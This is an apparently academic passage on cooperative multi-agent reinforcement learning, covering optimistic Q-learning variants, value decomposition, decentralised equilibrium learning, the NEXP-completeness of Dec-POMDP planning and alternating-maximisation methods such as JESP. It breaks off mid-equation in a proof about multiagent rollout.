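An agent that judges an action by its average reward counts its partner's mistakes against that action. In a common-payoff game, the agent has reason to ignore those mistakes because its partner has the same goal and will presumably learn to stop making them. Several variants of Q-learning build in this optimism. The table gives their rules for a single-round game, where $Q$ is an agent's estimate for the action it has just taken. With several states, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ replaces $r$.

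| Method | If the reward $r$ is above $Q$ | If the reward $r$ is below $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | add $\eta(r-Q)$ | add $\eta(r-Q)$ |
| Distributed | replace $Q$ with $r$ | no change |
| Hysteretic | add $\eta(r-Q)$ | add $c\,\eta(r-Q)$, with $c$ below 1 |
| Lenient | add $\eta(r-Q)$ | no change with probability $\ell$, otherwise add $\eta(r-Q)$ |

In distributed Q-learning, each agent estimates an action's value as the highest reward it has received from that action. In the climbing game, the row agent's three estimates end up at 11, 7 and 5, and the column agent's at 11, 7 and 6. The −30 payoffs don't affect these estimates, so both agents choose their first action.

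This optimism alone would still fail in the three-action penalty game, which has two equally good outcomes. Distributed Q-learning therefore adds a second rule: an agent changes its policy only when its highest estimate goes up. In a one-round game, the highest estimate is the best reward the team has received so far, so it goes up for every agent in the same round, and they all adopt the actions they have just played. In the penalty game, they keep whichever of the two best outcomes they reach first, because a later 10 from the other doesn't raise their highest estimate. If rewards and transitions involve no chance, the starting estimates are low enough and the agents explore enough, this procedure finds an optimal joint policy without communication.

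Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. How optimistic it is depends on $c$, the speed at which it learns from disappointments relative to successes. Take the first action in the climbing game against a partner who chooses at random. The rewards 11, −30 and 0 are equally likely, and with small steps the estimate settles where the upward and downward pushes cancel:

$$11-Q=c\,\bigl[(Q+30)+Q\bigr],\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q=\frac{11-30c}{1+2c}.$$

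With $c=1$ this is the ordinary average, −6.33, and with $c=0.1$ it is 6.67. The same calculation at $c=0.1$ gives the row agent 4.76 and 4.17 for its other two actions, and the column agent 3.33 and 5.42. Both agents now prefer the first action even while their partner is choosing at random. The condition on $c$ is stricter for the column agent, which prefers its first action only if $c$ is below 1/7.

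A lenient learner ignores a disappointment with probability $\ell$, which starts near 1 and falls as the agent gains experience with the action that led to it. A typical choice is $\ell=1-e^{-\kappa\tau}$, where $\kappa$ is a constant and $\tau$ is a "temperature" that drops a little each time the agent takes the action. The agent therefore behaves much like a distributed learner early on and becomes an ordinary learner in the end.

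Optimistic learning can fail when rewards are random. Suppose that the climbing game's payoff of 7 is replaced by an equal chance of 14 or 0. The average is still 7, and the team's best average payoff is still 11. A distributed learner will eventually record a 14 for its second action and never revise it, so both agents settle on that action and average 7. A hysteretic learner whose partner always plays the second action values its own second action at $14/(1+c)$, which is 12.7 for $c=0.1$. To rank it below 11, the agent needs $c$ above 3/11, or about 0.27. But it needed $c$ below 0.14 to avoid abandoning the first action when its partner acts at random, so no single value of $c$ meets both conditions.

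Leniency can do them one after the other. Both agents may at first prefer the second action because it sometimes pays 14. As they repeat it, their leniency towards it fades and its estimate falls towards 7. They have tried the first action much less, so its estimate is still high, and they are still lenient enough towards it to disregard the low payoffs from a few mismatches while both switch. Whether this works depends on how fast the temperatures fall, which someone has to tune for each problem.

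No setting removes the ambiguity. An agent that sees only its own actions and the reward can't tell an unlucky draw from a teammate's mistake, because both appear as a low reward. It therefore can't tell whether to average that reward in, as it should with bad luck, or forgive it, as it should with a mistake.

### Splitting one payoff into separate scores

Agents that train together can get around part of this by learning one estimate for the whole team. The difficulty is that each agent must later choose its action alone. Value decomposition solves this by building the team's estimate out of individual scores, in the simplest version by adding them up:

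$$Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)=\sum_i q_i(h_i,a_i).$$

Each $q_i$ depends only on what agent $i$ knows and does. Training adjusts all the scores together to reduce the squared error of their sum. Afterwards each agent picks the action with its own highest score, which also maximises the total because the total is just the sum of the scores. Sokota classes this method among the extensions of independent Q-learning, which it resembles more closely than it first appears to.

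A sum can represent very few payoff tables. If there are two agents with two actions each, the payoffs on one diagonal must have the same total as those on the other. The totals are 3 and 0 in the hikers' game and 0 and 2 in evasion, so a sum can't represent either game. In general, a sum requires the benefit of switching actions to be the same whatever the partner does, but coordination problems are those in which the benefit depends on the partner's action.

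When the true table can't be written exactly as a sum and the agents try all joint actions equally often, the closest sum gives each joint action its row's average plus its column's average, minus the average of the whole table. Here are the climbing game's true payoffs, each followed by its value in the closest sum.

| | Column: first | Column: second | Column: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: first | 11 → −9.2 | −30 → −10.6 | 0 → 0.8 |
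| Row: second | −30 → −8.6 | 7 → −9.9 | 6 → 1.4 |
| Row: third | 0 → −1.2 | 0 → −2.6 | 5 → 8.8 |

The summed scores now rank the best outcome among the worst and the outcome worth 5 as the best. Each agent's score for an action differs from that action's average payoff only by a constant, so the scores rank its actions as an independent learner would. Additive decomposition therefore reproduces relative overgeneralisation, even though training had access to every joint action and its reward.

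A later method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a neural network that gives the scores positive weights, which may depend on the state of the world. The total still rises when any one score rises, but the amount can vary, so QMIX can represent more payoff tables. Suppose two agents can each push a heavy door, and the payoff is 10 if both push, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. A sum can't represent this, because the payoffs for both and neither pushing would have to add up to the same total as the two payoffs for one pushing alone, and 10 + 0 is not 1 + 1. QMIX can, because pushing is better for each agent whatever the other does. It can't represent the hikers' game exactly, because Alice's better action there depends on Bob's.

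Agents trained together can also use a central critic, a value estimate that takes the full state and every agent's action as input. It can store the climbing game's table without error. In the usual version, though, each agent still changes its policy according to how well its action did with the actions its teammates actually took. Averaged over many samples, this again favours actions that suit the partner's current behaviour, and the agents don't use the critic's values to find the best joint action.

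### A switching rule that favours the best outcome

Local adjustments can lead a team to the global optimum if the agents make enough mistakes of the right kind. The following rule is for a one-round game that $n$ agents play again and again, each with the same number $m$ of actions. In every round, a random number that all of them can see picks one agent. The others repeat their last action. The chosen agent looks at the last payoff $U$ and, with probability

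$$e^{\alpha(u_{\min}-U)},$$

draws a new action at random from all $m$. Otherwise it repeats its last action as well. Here $u_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the payoffs and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A team at the bottom of the scale always redraws, and one with a high payoff rarely does. The agent doesn't need to know what the other actions would have earned, or even what its teammates did.

To see where this leads, treat each joint action as a state and follow the random walk between them. Take two joint actions $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf a'$ that differ in one agent's part. The walk moves from $\mathbf a$ to $\mathbf a'$ with probability $e^{\alpha(u_{\min}-U(\mathbf a))}/(nm)$. Now suppose that the team is at each joint action with probability

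$$p(\mathbf a)=\frac{e^{\alpha U(\mathbf a)}}{\sum_{\mathbf b}e^{\alpha U(\mathbf b)}}.$$

Multiply the two and $U(\mathbf a)$ cancels:

$$p(\mathbf a)\cdot\frac{e^{\alpha(u_{\min}-U(\mathbf a))}}{nm}=\frac{e^{\alpha u_{\min}}}{nm\sum_{\mathbf b}e^{\alpha U(\mathbf b)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for the reverse move, so when joint actions are distributed according to $p$, a move between any two of them is as likely as its reverse. This property, called detailed balance, means that $p$ stays the same from one round to the next. The walk can reach every joint action and can also stay where it is, so its distribution approaches $p$ from any starting point. Since $p$ is proportional to $e^{\alpha U}$, a large $\alpha$ puts nearly all the probability on the best joint actions. A large enough $\alpha$ therefore brings the long-run average payoff as close to the maximum as desired.

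The drawback is that agents can take a long time to reach the best joint choice. Suppose two agents choose "high" or "low". Matching on high pays 10, matching on low pays 5, and a mismatch pays 0. If both are on low, the chosen agent redraws with probability $e^{-5\alpha}$, and half of its redraws give low again. The agents therefore leave low with probability $e^{-5\alpha}/2$ per round, which takes $2e^{5\alpha}$ rounds on average. From a mismatch, they are as likely to return to matching on low as to match on high, so the expected time from both on low to the first high match is $4e^{5\alpha}+4$ rounds.

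| $\alpha$ | Rounds before leaving low | Rounds until the first match on high | Long-run share of rounds on high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 53 | 91.3% |
| 1 | 297 | 598 | 99.3% |
| 2 | 44,000 | 88,000 | 99.995% |
| 3 | 6.5 million | 13 million | 99.99997% |

In this game $\alpha=1$ is a good compromise, but some games have none. If matching on low gave a payoff of 9.5, the team would need an $\alpha$ of about 2.8 to average 9.9, and it would then take about 550 billion rounds to leave low. The closer the second-best outcome is to the best, the larger $\alpha$ must be for the team to distinguish them, and a large $\alpha$ makes both hard to leave. The rule also needs deterministic payoffs, because a lucky draw would keep the team on a bad joint action.

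Log-linear learning, an older rule from game theory, has the same long-run distribution. Under this rule, the chosen agent picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha U}$, where $U$ is what the action would earn if the other agents kept their current actions. The agent has to know these payoffs, and in the example this knowledge only shortens the wait to leave low to $1+e^{5\alpha}$ rounds.

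This is compatible with Garrido-Merchán's calculation that noisy learning settles on the safer equilibrium in the stag hunt. Log-linear learning maximises a game's potential, a function that changes by the same amount as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. In the stag hunt, the potential is highest at the safer equilibrium, where both agents hunt hares. In a common-payoff game, the shared payoff is the potential, so maximising the potential also maximises the team's payoff.

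### What one bit of feedback can do

The switching rule is slow because the team has to leave each trap one step at a time. The team could instead sample joint policies from scratch if the agents could mark the good ones. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026) do this with one bit per agent.

The method is for stochastic games, in which a state changes over time and the agents' payoffs may differ. Each agent sees the state and its own actions and rewards. Time is divided into phases. At the start of each phase, every agent picks a deterministic policy at random and then follows it, except that at each step it takes a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$. At the end of the phase, each agent estimates how much it earned and how much its best response would have earned. If its policy fell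 short of the best response by more than a set tolerance, it broadcasts 0, for "discontent". Otherwise it broadcasts 1, for "content", with a probability that rises with its payoff, and 0 the rest of the time.

If the agents share a payoff $U$ with a known upper limit $C$, that probability can be $\xi^{\,C-U}$, where $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that they have all agreed on. In the game of high and low, with $C=10$ and $\xi=0.8$, both agents always send 1 after matching on high. After matching on low, each sends 1 with probability $0.8^5\approx0.33$, so both do with probability 0.11. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, so at least one agent always sends 0. The agents try the four joint actions equally often, so a unanimous 1 follows high about nine times as often as low. Each agent counts how often each of its own policies came with a unanimous 1, and finally commits to the one with the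 highest count. They can't get stuck on low, because they don't commit to any policy until they have finished exploring.

The mathematics is close to that of the switching rule. Among the rounds in which every agent is content, each equilibrium appears with probability proportional to $e^{\beta W}$, where $\beta=-\ln\xi$ and $W$ is the total welfare. Welfare can be the sum of the agents' payoffs or a measure that also rewards fairness. In a common-payoff game, the sum is largest at the equilibrium with the highest payoff, which is the best joint policy of this type. Kiremitci and Sayin (2026) remark in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* that agents that care only about total welfare don't need the best-response check and, in a one-round game, don't need the phases either.

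Kiremitci and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total shortfall compared with playing the best equilibrium from the start. After $T$ steps, its expected value is at most

$$C_1+C_2\log T+\bar C\,\varepsilon\,T.$$

The logarithmic term comes from exploring and from occasionally committing to the wrong policy. The last term, which grows steadily, arises because the agents judge policies while everyone makes random moves at rate $\varepsilon$, and the policy that looks best under those conditions may be slightly worse than the best one once the random moves stop. A second version of the method mixes exploration with exploitation, using an extra bit per phase to announce "explore" or "exploit", and has a bound of the same form.

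The bound is logarithmic, but its constants are large because the number of exploration phases grows roughly with the square of the number of joint policies. Two agents with two actions in each of ten states already have about a million joint policies. Kiremitci and colleagues suggest that practical versions restrict the agents to a smaller class of policies, although the agents then miss any better policies outside that class.

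The proof also assumes that phases are long enough for accurate estimates, that every bit arrives, and that there is exactly one best equilibrium. The last assumption excludes the matching game from the previous section, which has two outcomes worth 10. In that game, each agent would see both of its actions approved equally often, so the two agents might commit to different actions. Agents that can observe each other's actions avoid this problem because they can count joint policies.

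Kiremitci and Sayin drop the requirement that every bit arrives, but only for one-round games played repeatedly. Agents communicate with whichever neighbours they can reach at the time. Each bit refers to one phase, so agents can't just average what they hear. They pass on dated tables of everyone's recent bits, discard entries on which their sources disagree, and take a majority vote across successive tables. The regret bound keeps the same form. Both papers build on work from the early 2010s in which agents did not share whether they were content. Those methods select efficient outcomes only in the limit as exploration goes to zero, and agents learn more slowly when they explore less.

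### Proofs for teams that exchange no messages

Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that agents can converge to an optimal joint policy without exchanging messages, provided every agent sees the state. Each agent uses only the state, its own actions and its own costs. Earlier guarantees this strong required a game whose state never changes, an explicit coordination mechanism, or agents that could see each other's actions.

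In this method, agents evaluate their current policies over short periods with a form of Q-learning, and experiment with new policies over longer ones. The proof starts from an idealised rule that the agents couldn't run with the information they have, and shows that the learning process approximates it. Under this rule, a common-interest team reaches an optimal joint policy almost regardless of what the agents do when they are neither experimenting nor already at an optimum. The team finds the optimum through its experiments, as it does through random redraws under the switching rule, and the number of joint policies to search grows just as explosively.

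Agents that search less deliberately are again guaranteed only to reach an equilibrium. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) study agents that also see the state and their own rewards and send no messages. The agents keep their policies fixed for a long batch of steps, so that each faces a stationary environment, and revise them between batches. Older methods of this type switch straight to the newly learned best response. In the soft version, an agent moves the values it acts on only part of the way towards the new estimates. It also never stops exploring, and it uses expected SARSA, which learns the value of the policy the agent actually follows, including its random moves.

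Martucci and colleagues prove convergence if the batches are large enough and the game is weakly acyclic, which means that from every joint policy some sequence of single-agent best responses leads to an equilibrium. Common-payoff games are weakly acyclic because each such step raises the shared payoff and there are finitely many policies. The agents end at an equilibrium among policies that keep exploring at the chosen rate. The result holds for any exploration rate, whereas the older method needed a small one.

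How much the agents change their strategies between batches can determine which equilibrium they reach. Martucci and colleagues showed this for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player remembers the previous round. Smaller steps made cooperation more likely for some payoffs and mutual defection more likely for others, depending on how much better the actions played at each equilibrium did than the alternatives. They suspect that similar effects occur more widely. In a team, smaller steps would then favour some equilibria over others for reasons that need not be related to the payoff.

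A shared random seed can make the problem much easier in games where the agents are interchangeable. *Kant-Q* (2026) looks for the best outcome in which all agents take the same action, and learns only from steps on which their actions match. If $N$ agents explore independently, each with probability $\varepsilon$ and each choosing among $m$ actions, they all try a particular new action together with probability $(\varepsilon/m)^N$. For two agents with ten actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this happens once in 10,000 visits to a state. If they agree on a random seed before play, their exploratory actions always match, so they explore together on one visit in ten and try that particular action together on one in 100. Each agent then has exactly the experience of a single Q-learner, so the known single-agent learning rates apply, and adding more agents slows learning very little.

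This would solve the game of high and low almost immediately, but it would leave Alice and Bob in the same room forever. Evasion is a symmetric game, and its best outcome requires the players to do different things.

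## Why does private information make the best joint policy so hard to compute?

Planning is comparatively easy when every agent can see the full state, because a planner can treat the team as a single agent that chooses joint actions. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, joint actions. But the planner can still find the best joint action for each state separately. This is quick with two or three agents, whereas the problem is hard even for two when they have private information.

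### Bob's situation depends on Alice's policy

The casino game from the first section, which Sokota calls guess the hat, is a small example. Alice can call the game off if the coin lands tails, and Bob picks a hat without knowing how it landed. Suppose Alice calls the game off on tails with probability $x$. If Bob gets to pick, the probability that the coin landed heads is

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+(1-x)/2}=\frac{1}{2-x}.$$

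The right-hand hat gives a payoff of 1 after heads and −2 after tails, so picking it is worth $(2x-1)/(2-x)$ on average. This average rises from −0.5 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but Bob sees the same thing whatever $x$ is.

An agent acting alone can work out what to believe from its own actions and observations, even if the state is hidden. Bob's belief also depends on what Alice would have done if the coin had landed tails, which he can't learn from anything he observes.

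Dynamic programming normally starts with the last decision and works backwards, which fails here because the last decision is Bob's. A planner could instead guess one agent's policy and compute the best response to it, but the result depends on the guess. If the planner assumes that Bob picks the left-hand hat, Alice should play on after tails, which is then worth 1 instead of 0. Both hats are then worth −0.5 to Bob, so he has no reason to switch. In this equilibrium, the pair loses 0.5 on average, while the best joint policy wins 0.5.

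Alice's decision affects the payoff directly and also changes what Bob can infer. Control theorists call the second effect signalling. A planner has to account for both effects, and the second depends on how Bob will interpret her decision.

### How many joint policies are there?

The obvious alternative is to list every joint policy and pick the best. A deterministic policy needs one action for each sequence of observations the agent might have received. It doesn't need to list the agent's past actions, because the policy and the observations determine them. If there are two possible observations and four steps, the agent chooses its first action before observing anything, and then faces 2, 4 and 8 possible sequences. That makes 15 choices. With three actions, each agent has $3^{15}$, or about 14 million, policies. In general, an agent with $m$ actions, $k$ observations (at least two) and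 $T$ steps has

$$m^{(k^T-1)/(k-1)}$$

deterministic policies. The number of steps appears in an exponent of an exponent.

| Steps | Observation sequences per agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 729 |
| 4 | 15 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | about 4 × 10²⁹ |
| 6 | 63 | about 10⁶⁰ |

A computer that evaluated a billion joint policies per second would finish the four-step game in under two and a half days but would need about 12 trillion years for the five-step game.

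The number of policies only partly explains the difficulty. A central controller that receives both agents' observations has even more policies. In the four-step game, it has 9 joint actions and 85 possible sequences of joint observations, which gives $9^{85}$ policies, or about $10^{81}$. Yet its problem is easier, because it can work backwards and choose the best joint action for each sequence separately.

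Separate agents can't split the problem up in this way. If Alice hears a noise on the left, she has to do the same thing whether Bob heard it on the left or on the right, because she can't tell these situations apart. Changing her action changes the payoff in both situations, and may change what Bob should do in each. Even a game with a single step can be hard for this reason. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1982 that a simple decision problem of this type is NP-complete with just two decision makers, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

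### How hard is the general problem?

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) established how hard it is to find the best joint policy in games with several steps. They studied the yes-or-no problem of whether any joint policy has an expected payoff of at least $K$. Finding the best joint policy is at least as hard as solving this problem, whose complexity depends on what the agents know when they act, as the table shows for games with fewer steps than states.

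| What each agent can base its actions on | Complexity |
|---|---|
| The full state | P-complete |
| All agents' observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Only its own observations | NEXP-complete |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, where the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though they may take much longer than polynomial time. NEXP contains those for which a computer could check a supplied correct answer in exponential time. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class.

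The team problem belongs to NEXP because a joint policy is an exponentially long table, and a computer can work out a given policy's expected payoff in exponential time. The difficult part of the proof is showing that no problem in NEXP is harder than the team problem.

### A tiling puzzle in the form of a team game

Bernstein and colleagues do this by converting a puzzle known to be NEXP-complete into a game for two agents. The puzzle specifies a set of tile types, rules about which types may be neighbours, the tile for one corner, and the width $n$ of a square board. The question is whether tiles of these types can fill the board without breaking a rule. A board with $n=1024$ has over a million squares, but the puzzle's description is short because it gives the board's size only as the number 1024.

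In the game, each agent learns the location of a random square and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares, or the wrong tile when both have the corner. If a valid tiling exists, they can agree on it beforehand and never lose a point. If none exists, every joint policy breaks a rule for some pair of squares, so its expected payoff is below 0. Determining whether the best joint policy has an expected payoff of 0 therefore solves the puzzle.

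The agents must not see each other's squares. In a row of three squares where the only permitted pair of neighbours is red on the left and blue on the right, no valid tiling exists, because the middle square would have to be both colours. Agents who could see both squares would still pass every test, since the one on the left could say "red" and the other "blue". An agent that knows only that it has the middle square can't tell which colour to name. Private information therefore forces each agent to settle on one answer per square, and to pass every test those answers have to form a valid tiling.

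The game also needs a short description. If its state recorded both squares, a board with $n=1024$ would require about a trillion states. Instead, the agents receive their locations one bit at a time, and the state stores only one randomly chosen bit of each location. After naming their tiles, the agents repeat their locations bit by bit, while a small automaton checks whether the squares are identical or adjacent. An agent doesn't know which of its bits the state has stored, so lying about any of them risks a penalty. The whole game takes 44 steps.

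Each agent can see the bit stored from its partner's location, and the proof shows that this doesn't help them cheat. With these bits, the two agents' observations together always reveal the full state. The problem is therefore NEXP-complete even when nothing is hidden from the team as a whole.

This construction leaves open whether a nearly optimal joint policy is also hard to find. On the board with $n=1024$, the agents could name the corner tile every time and repeat their locations truthfully. They would risk a penalty only if their squares were neighbours, so they would lose less than two millionths of a point on average. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003) proved in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* that guaranteeing a joint policy close to the optimum is NEXP-hard too. Their proof uses multi-prover interactive protocols, in which an examiner questions several parties who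 can't talk to each other. A well-designed protocol catches a false claim with high probability, so a team with no valid answer does much worse than a team that has one.

### What does this mean for practical games?

Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every game of this kind. Unlike most claims of intractability, this one doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Most researchers believe that some problems in NEXP take more than exponential time, and if they're right, some team games do too. The hardness result is also evidence against an efficient general way of turning a team problem into a single-agent one. An exact conversion is possible using an imaginary coordinator who knows only what is public, but the new problem can be exponentially larger. If the game has no final step, no algorithm can answer the yes-or-no question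 in every case, even for a single agent that can't see the state.

The theorem describes how the time grows across all possible games, including games that are tiling puzzles in disguise. It doesn't imply that any particular game is hard, and a game that someone wants to solve may have a structure that makes it much easier. It also doesn't imply that good joint policies are rare. A program may find the best one quickly and then take a very long time to prove that no other is better.

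The Dec-Tiger benchmark illustrates the difference. Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. At each step, each agent can open one of the doors or listen, which gives it an unreliable private hint. Each agent has three actions and two possible observations, as in the table of joint policies above. With ten steps there are about $10^{976}$ joint policies, but Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, report that an exact solver found the best one in 271 seconds.

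The solver builds joint policies piece by piece. For each partial policy, it calculates an optimistic estimate of the payoff, for example by assuming that the agents could pool their observations from then on. It always extends the partial policy with the highest estimate. Once a finished joint policy is worth at least as much as every remaining estimate, the solver can ignore the rest.

Older versions of this search chose all the actions for a step at once. In the fourth step of Dec-Tiger, each agent has eight possible observation sequences, so a candidate had $3^{16}$, or 43 million, possible extensions. Koops (2025) describes algorithms that choose one agent's action for one observation sequence at a time, so each choice has three options. The number of complete joint policies stays the same, but the search can reject a bad one after fewer choices. The solver also merges observation sequences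 when treating them alike can't lower the payoff.

The growth still limits the solver. It solved Dec-Tiger in 1 second with eight steps, 6 seconds with nine and 271 seconds with ten. In another benchmark, in which two agents push boxes, it took 18 seconds with four steps and ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory with five.

### When is the problem easier?

A team problem becomes easier when an agent can't learn anything useful about its teammates from its own history. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Agents* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2003) gives the example of two robots trying to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each sees only its own position. If neither can affect the other's movements or observations, a robot can't use its own past positions to infer where the other is, so it can choose its move using only its current position and the time. On a grid of 100 squares with ten steps,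 this takes a table of at most 1,000 entries instead of one entry for every possible path. The problem is then NP-complete, since a computer can check such a short policy in polynomial time. If a rope connects the robots, each tug gives one of them a clue about the other, so their histories matter again.

Goldman and Zilberstein prove that letting the agents communicate doesn't lower the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they study. One reason is that sending a message reduces the shared payoff in their model, so the worst cases include games in which messages reduce the payoff by more than the information in them can add.

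Who learns what from whom matters more. In a quasi-classical information structure, an agent whose situation depends on another agent's earlier action also knows whatever that other agent knew when it acted. Guess the hat doesn't have this structure, because Alice's decision determines whether Bob gets to pick, but he doesn't know what she knew about the coin. A team has this structure if every agent learns the others' observations and actions one step late. Each agent's latest observation is still private, but no agent needs to work out what a teammate's past action was meant to signal.

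Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, use this property to plan both what the agents do and what else they share. They modify the problem so that some past actions are also public, solve it, and then convert the solution back without losing any payoff. In the modified problem, the probability of each state and each combination of private information, given what is public, doesn't depend on the policies the agents used earlier. The planner can therefore work backwards without trying every possible past policy, which it couldn't do in guess the hat.

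For several such sharing rules, Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets within any fixed distance of the optimum in quasi-polynomial time. This means that the time grows roughly like $N^{\log N}$, which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential. The proof needs several further conditions:

- The agents' combined observations must be informative enough about the state. Old observations then matter less and less, and the planner can drop them.
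- The observations of all agents but one must still distinguish different beliefs about the state, whichever agent is left out.
- Agents must decide what to share using only public information. Otherwise, staying silent could itself be a signal.
- An action that has no effect on the state must not become part of what the agents later know.
- The planner must be able to solve each single-step team problem quickly, although such problems are NP-hard in general.

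Liu and colleagues show that dropping any one of the middle three conditions can make the problem NP-hard or PSPACE-hard again. Problems that aren't quasi-classical are PSPACE-hard even if the first four conditions hold.

More sharing also doesn't guarantee a better result in practice. In one of their experiments, on a small grid, agents that shared everything scored 0.48 over four steps, while agents that learned each other's observations one step late scored 0.14. Over ten steps, full sharing scored 0.15 and delayed sharing scored 0.73. Extra information can't make the best joint policy worse, because the agents could ignore it, so the algorithm must have failed to find a good policy in the larger problem.

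Al-Husseini and colleagues study semi-decentralised control, in which teams can share information only some of the time, depending on where the agents are or what they do. The general problem is still NEXP-complete because it includes teams that can never communicate. But whenever the agents pool what they know, the planner can evaluate their situation as if they were a single agent. In a version of Dec-Tiger with occasional sharing, planning time for ten steps fell from 271 seconds to less than one, and the best payoff rose from 15.2 to 34.7. Full sharing would have given 60.5.

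The benefit of communication depends on when the agents can use it. In a six-step Mars rover benchmark, communication beacons at the drilling sites raised the payoff from 18.62 to 20.06, almost as much as full sharing did, and cut the solving time from 4 seconds to 2. Beacons at the survey sites left the payoff at 18.62, and solving took 143 seconds because the solver had to plan for communication that turned out to be useless.

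## What is gained and lost when agents improve their policies one at a time?

Exact solvers run out of time or memory on all but small games. Improving one agent's policy while the others keep theirs, then moving on to the next agent, takes much less computation. The team's payoff never falls, but the process may end at a Nash equilibrium with a payoff far below that of the best joint policy.

### Taking turns

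*Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) built an algorithm on this idea, called joint equilibrium-based search for policies (JESP). A planner starts with a random joint policy, picks an agent, and computes that agent's best policy given the others' current policies. It then does the same for the next agent and keeps cycling through the team. Researchers call the general procedure alternating maximisation, hill-climbing or coordinate ascent (*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, 2011).

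Write $J(\pi)$ for the team's expected payoff and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$. If agent $i$ switches from $\pi_i$ to its best policy $\pi_i'$, then

$$J(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})=\max_{\hat\pi_i}J(\hat\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\ \ge\ J(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}),$$

because the old policy was among the candidates. This argument needs the shared payoff. If each agent had its own, one agent's gain could be another's loss.

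An agent changes its policy only if the change raises the payoff, so the team never returns to a joint policy it has left. Since a finite game has finitely many deterministic joint policies, the process must end. The planner stops once no agent can find an improvement by changing only its own policy, which makes the joint policy a Nash equilibrium.

In Dec-Tiger with three steps, each agent has 2,187 policies, so there are about 4.8 million joint policies, but a single turn compares only one agent's 2,187. Nair and colleagues further reduced the computation in each turn with dynamic programming. During its turn, an agent can correctly treat its teammate as part of the environment, because the teammate's policy stays the same. But the teammate's next action depends on what it has observed, which the agent doesn't know. The agent therefore tracks the probability of each combination of world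 state and teammate's history, such as the tiger being on the left and the teammate having heard it there twice.

This method cut the time for three steps from 318 seconds to an amount too small to measure. Six steps took 1.4 seconds and seven took 30, so the time still grows quickly as the teammate's possible histories multiply.

In one variant of the game, opening the right-hand door together earns 20 if the treasure is behind it and 0 if the tiger is. The best policy for two steps is to open that door together both times, which earns 20 in total on average. JESP sometimes stopped at −4, the payoff when both agents only listen. If one agent opened the right-hand door while the other listened, the payoff for that step would be −46 on average, or −7.5 if the agent opening the door had just heard the tiger on the left. Listening together gives −2 per step, so neither agent changes its policy.

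The rule about ties can also keep a team from improving. In the bad equilibrium of guess the hat, both hats are worth the same to Bob, so under the rule he stays with the left-hand one. If he switched, Alice's best response would be to call the game off on tails, and the payoff would rise from −0.5 to 0.5.

Nair and colleagues found that random restarts could recover the best policy in the tiger game. Restarts work well when a large share of starting points lead to the optimum. In the climbing game, three of the nine starting cells do, so the probability that ten restarts all miss it is $(2/3)^{10}$, or 1.7%. But if a game has ten states that come up whatever the agents do, each with its own copy of the climbing game, a restart has to draw a good cell in all ten. That happens about once in 59,000 attempts.

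Later versions of JESP cover games without a final step. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) replaces each agent's full memory with a small controller, and *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs* (2023) adds a variant that learns from simulated play. Both methods still search for a Nash equilibrium.

### Splitting a joint decision into smaller ones

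When every agent can see the state, the team doesn't have to compute a whole policy at each turn. In *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2019) has the agents take turns within the improvement step of policy iteration. Ordinary improvement compares every joint action in a state, which takes $m^n$ evaluations for $n$ agents with $m$ actions each. In Bertsekas's version, the agents choose in order, and each compares its own $m$ actions, assuming that the agents before it take their new actions and the agents after it take their old ones. This takes only $mn$ evaluations.

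Bertsekas gives the example of a team of spiders chasing a fly on a grid. Each spider can stay where it is or move in one of four directions. Ten spiders have about 9.8 million joint moves, but choosing moves one spider at a time takes only 50 evaluations.

To see why the payoff can't fall, take two agents with the old joint policy $\pi=(\pi_1,\pi_2)$. Let $v_t^\pi(s)$ be the total reward they can expect from step $t$ onwards if they are in state $s$, and let

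$$q_t(s,a_1,a_2)=\mathbb E\bigl[r+v^\pi_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a_1,a_2\bigr]$$

be the value of taking actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ now and then returning to the old policy. The agents choose their new actions in turn:

$$\pi_1'(s)=\arg\max_{a_1}q_t(s,a_1,\pi_2(s)),\qquad \pi_2'(s)=\arg\max_{a_2}q_t(s,\pi_1'(s),a_2).$$

The proof works backwards from the end of the game, where no reward is left and the two policies are equally good. Suppose the new policy is at least as good as the old one from step $t+1$ onwards. Then

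$$\begin{aligned}
v_t^{\pi'}(s)&=\mathbb E\bigl[r+v^{\pi'}_{t+1}(s')\mid s,\pi_1'(s),\pi_2'(s)\bigr]\\
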